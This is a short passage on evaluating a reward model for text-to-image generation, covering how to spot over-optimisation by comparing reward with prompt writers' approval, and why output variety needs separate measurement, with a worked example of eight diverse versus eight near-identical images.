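If the reward tracks intent, later versions of the model should get both higher rewards and more approval from the people who wrote the prompts. Over-optimisation would begin where the reward keeps rising but their approval starts to fall. If strangers still approved of the images when the prompt writers did not, the model would be matching average taste.

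Average approval can hide a loss of variety, so variety has to be measured separately. Suppose users find half of the images from each of two generators usable. If the first produces eight unrelated images per prompt, 99.6% of users will get at least one they can use, but if the second produces eight near-copies, only half will.
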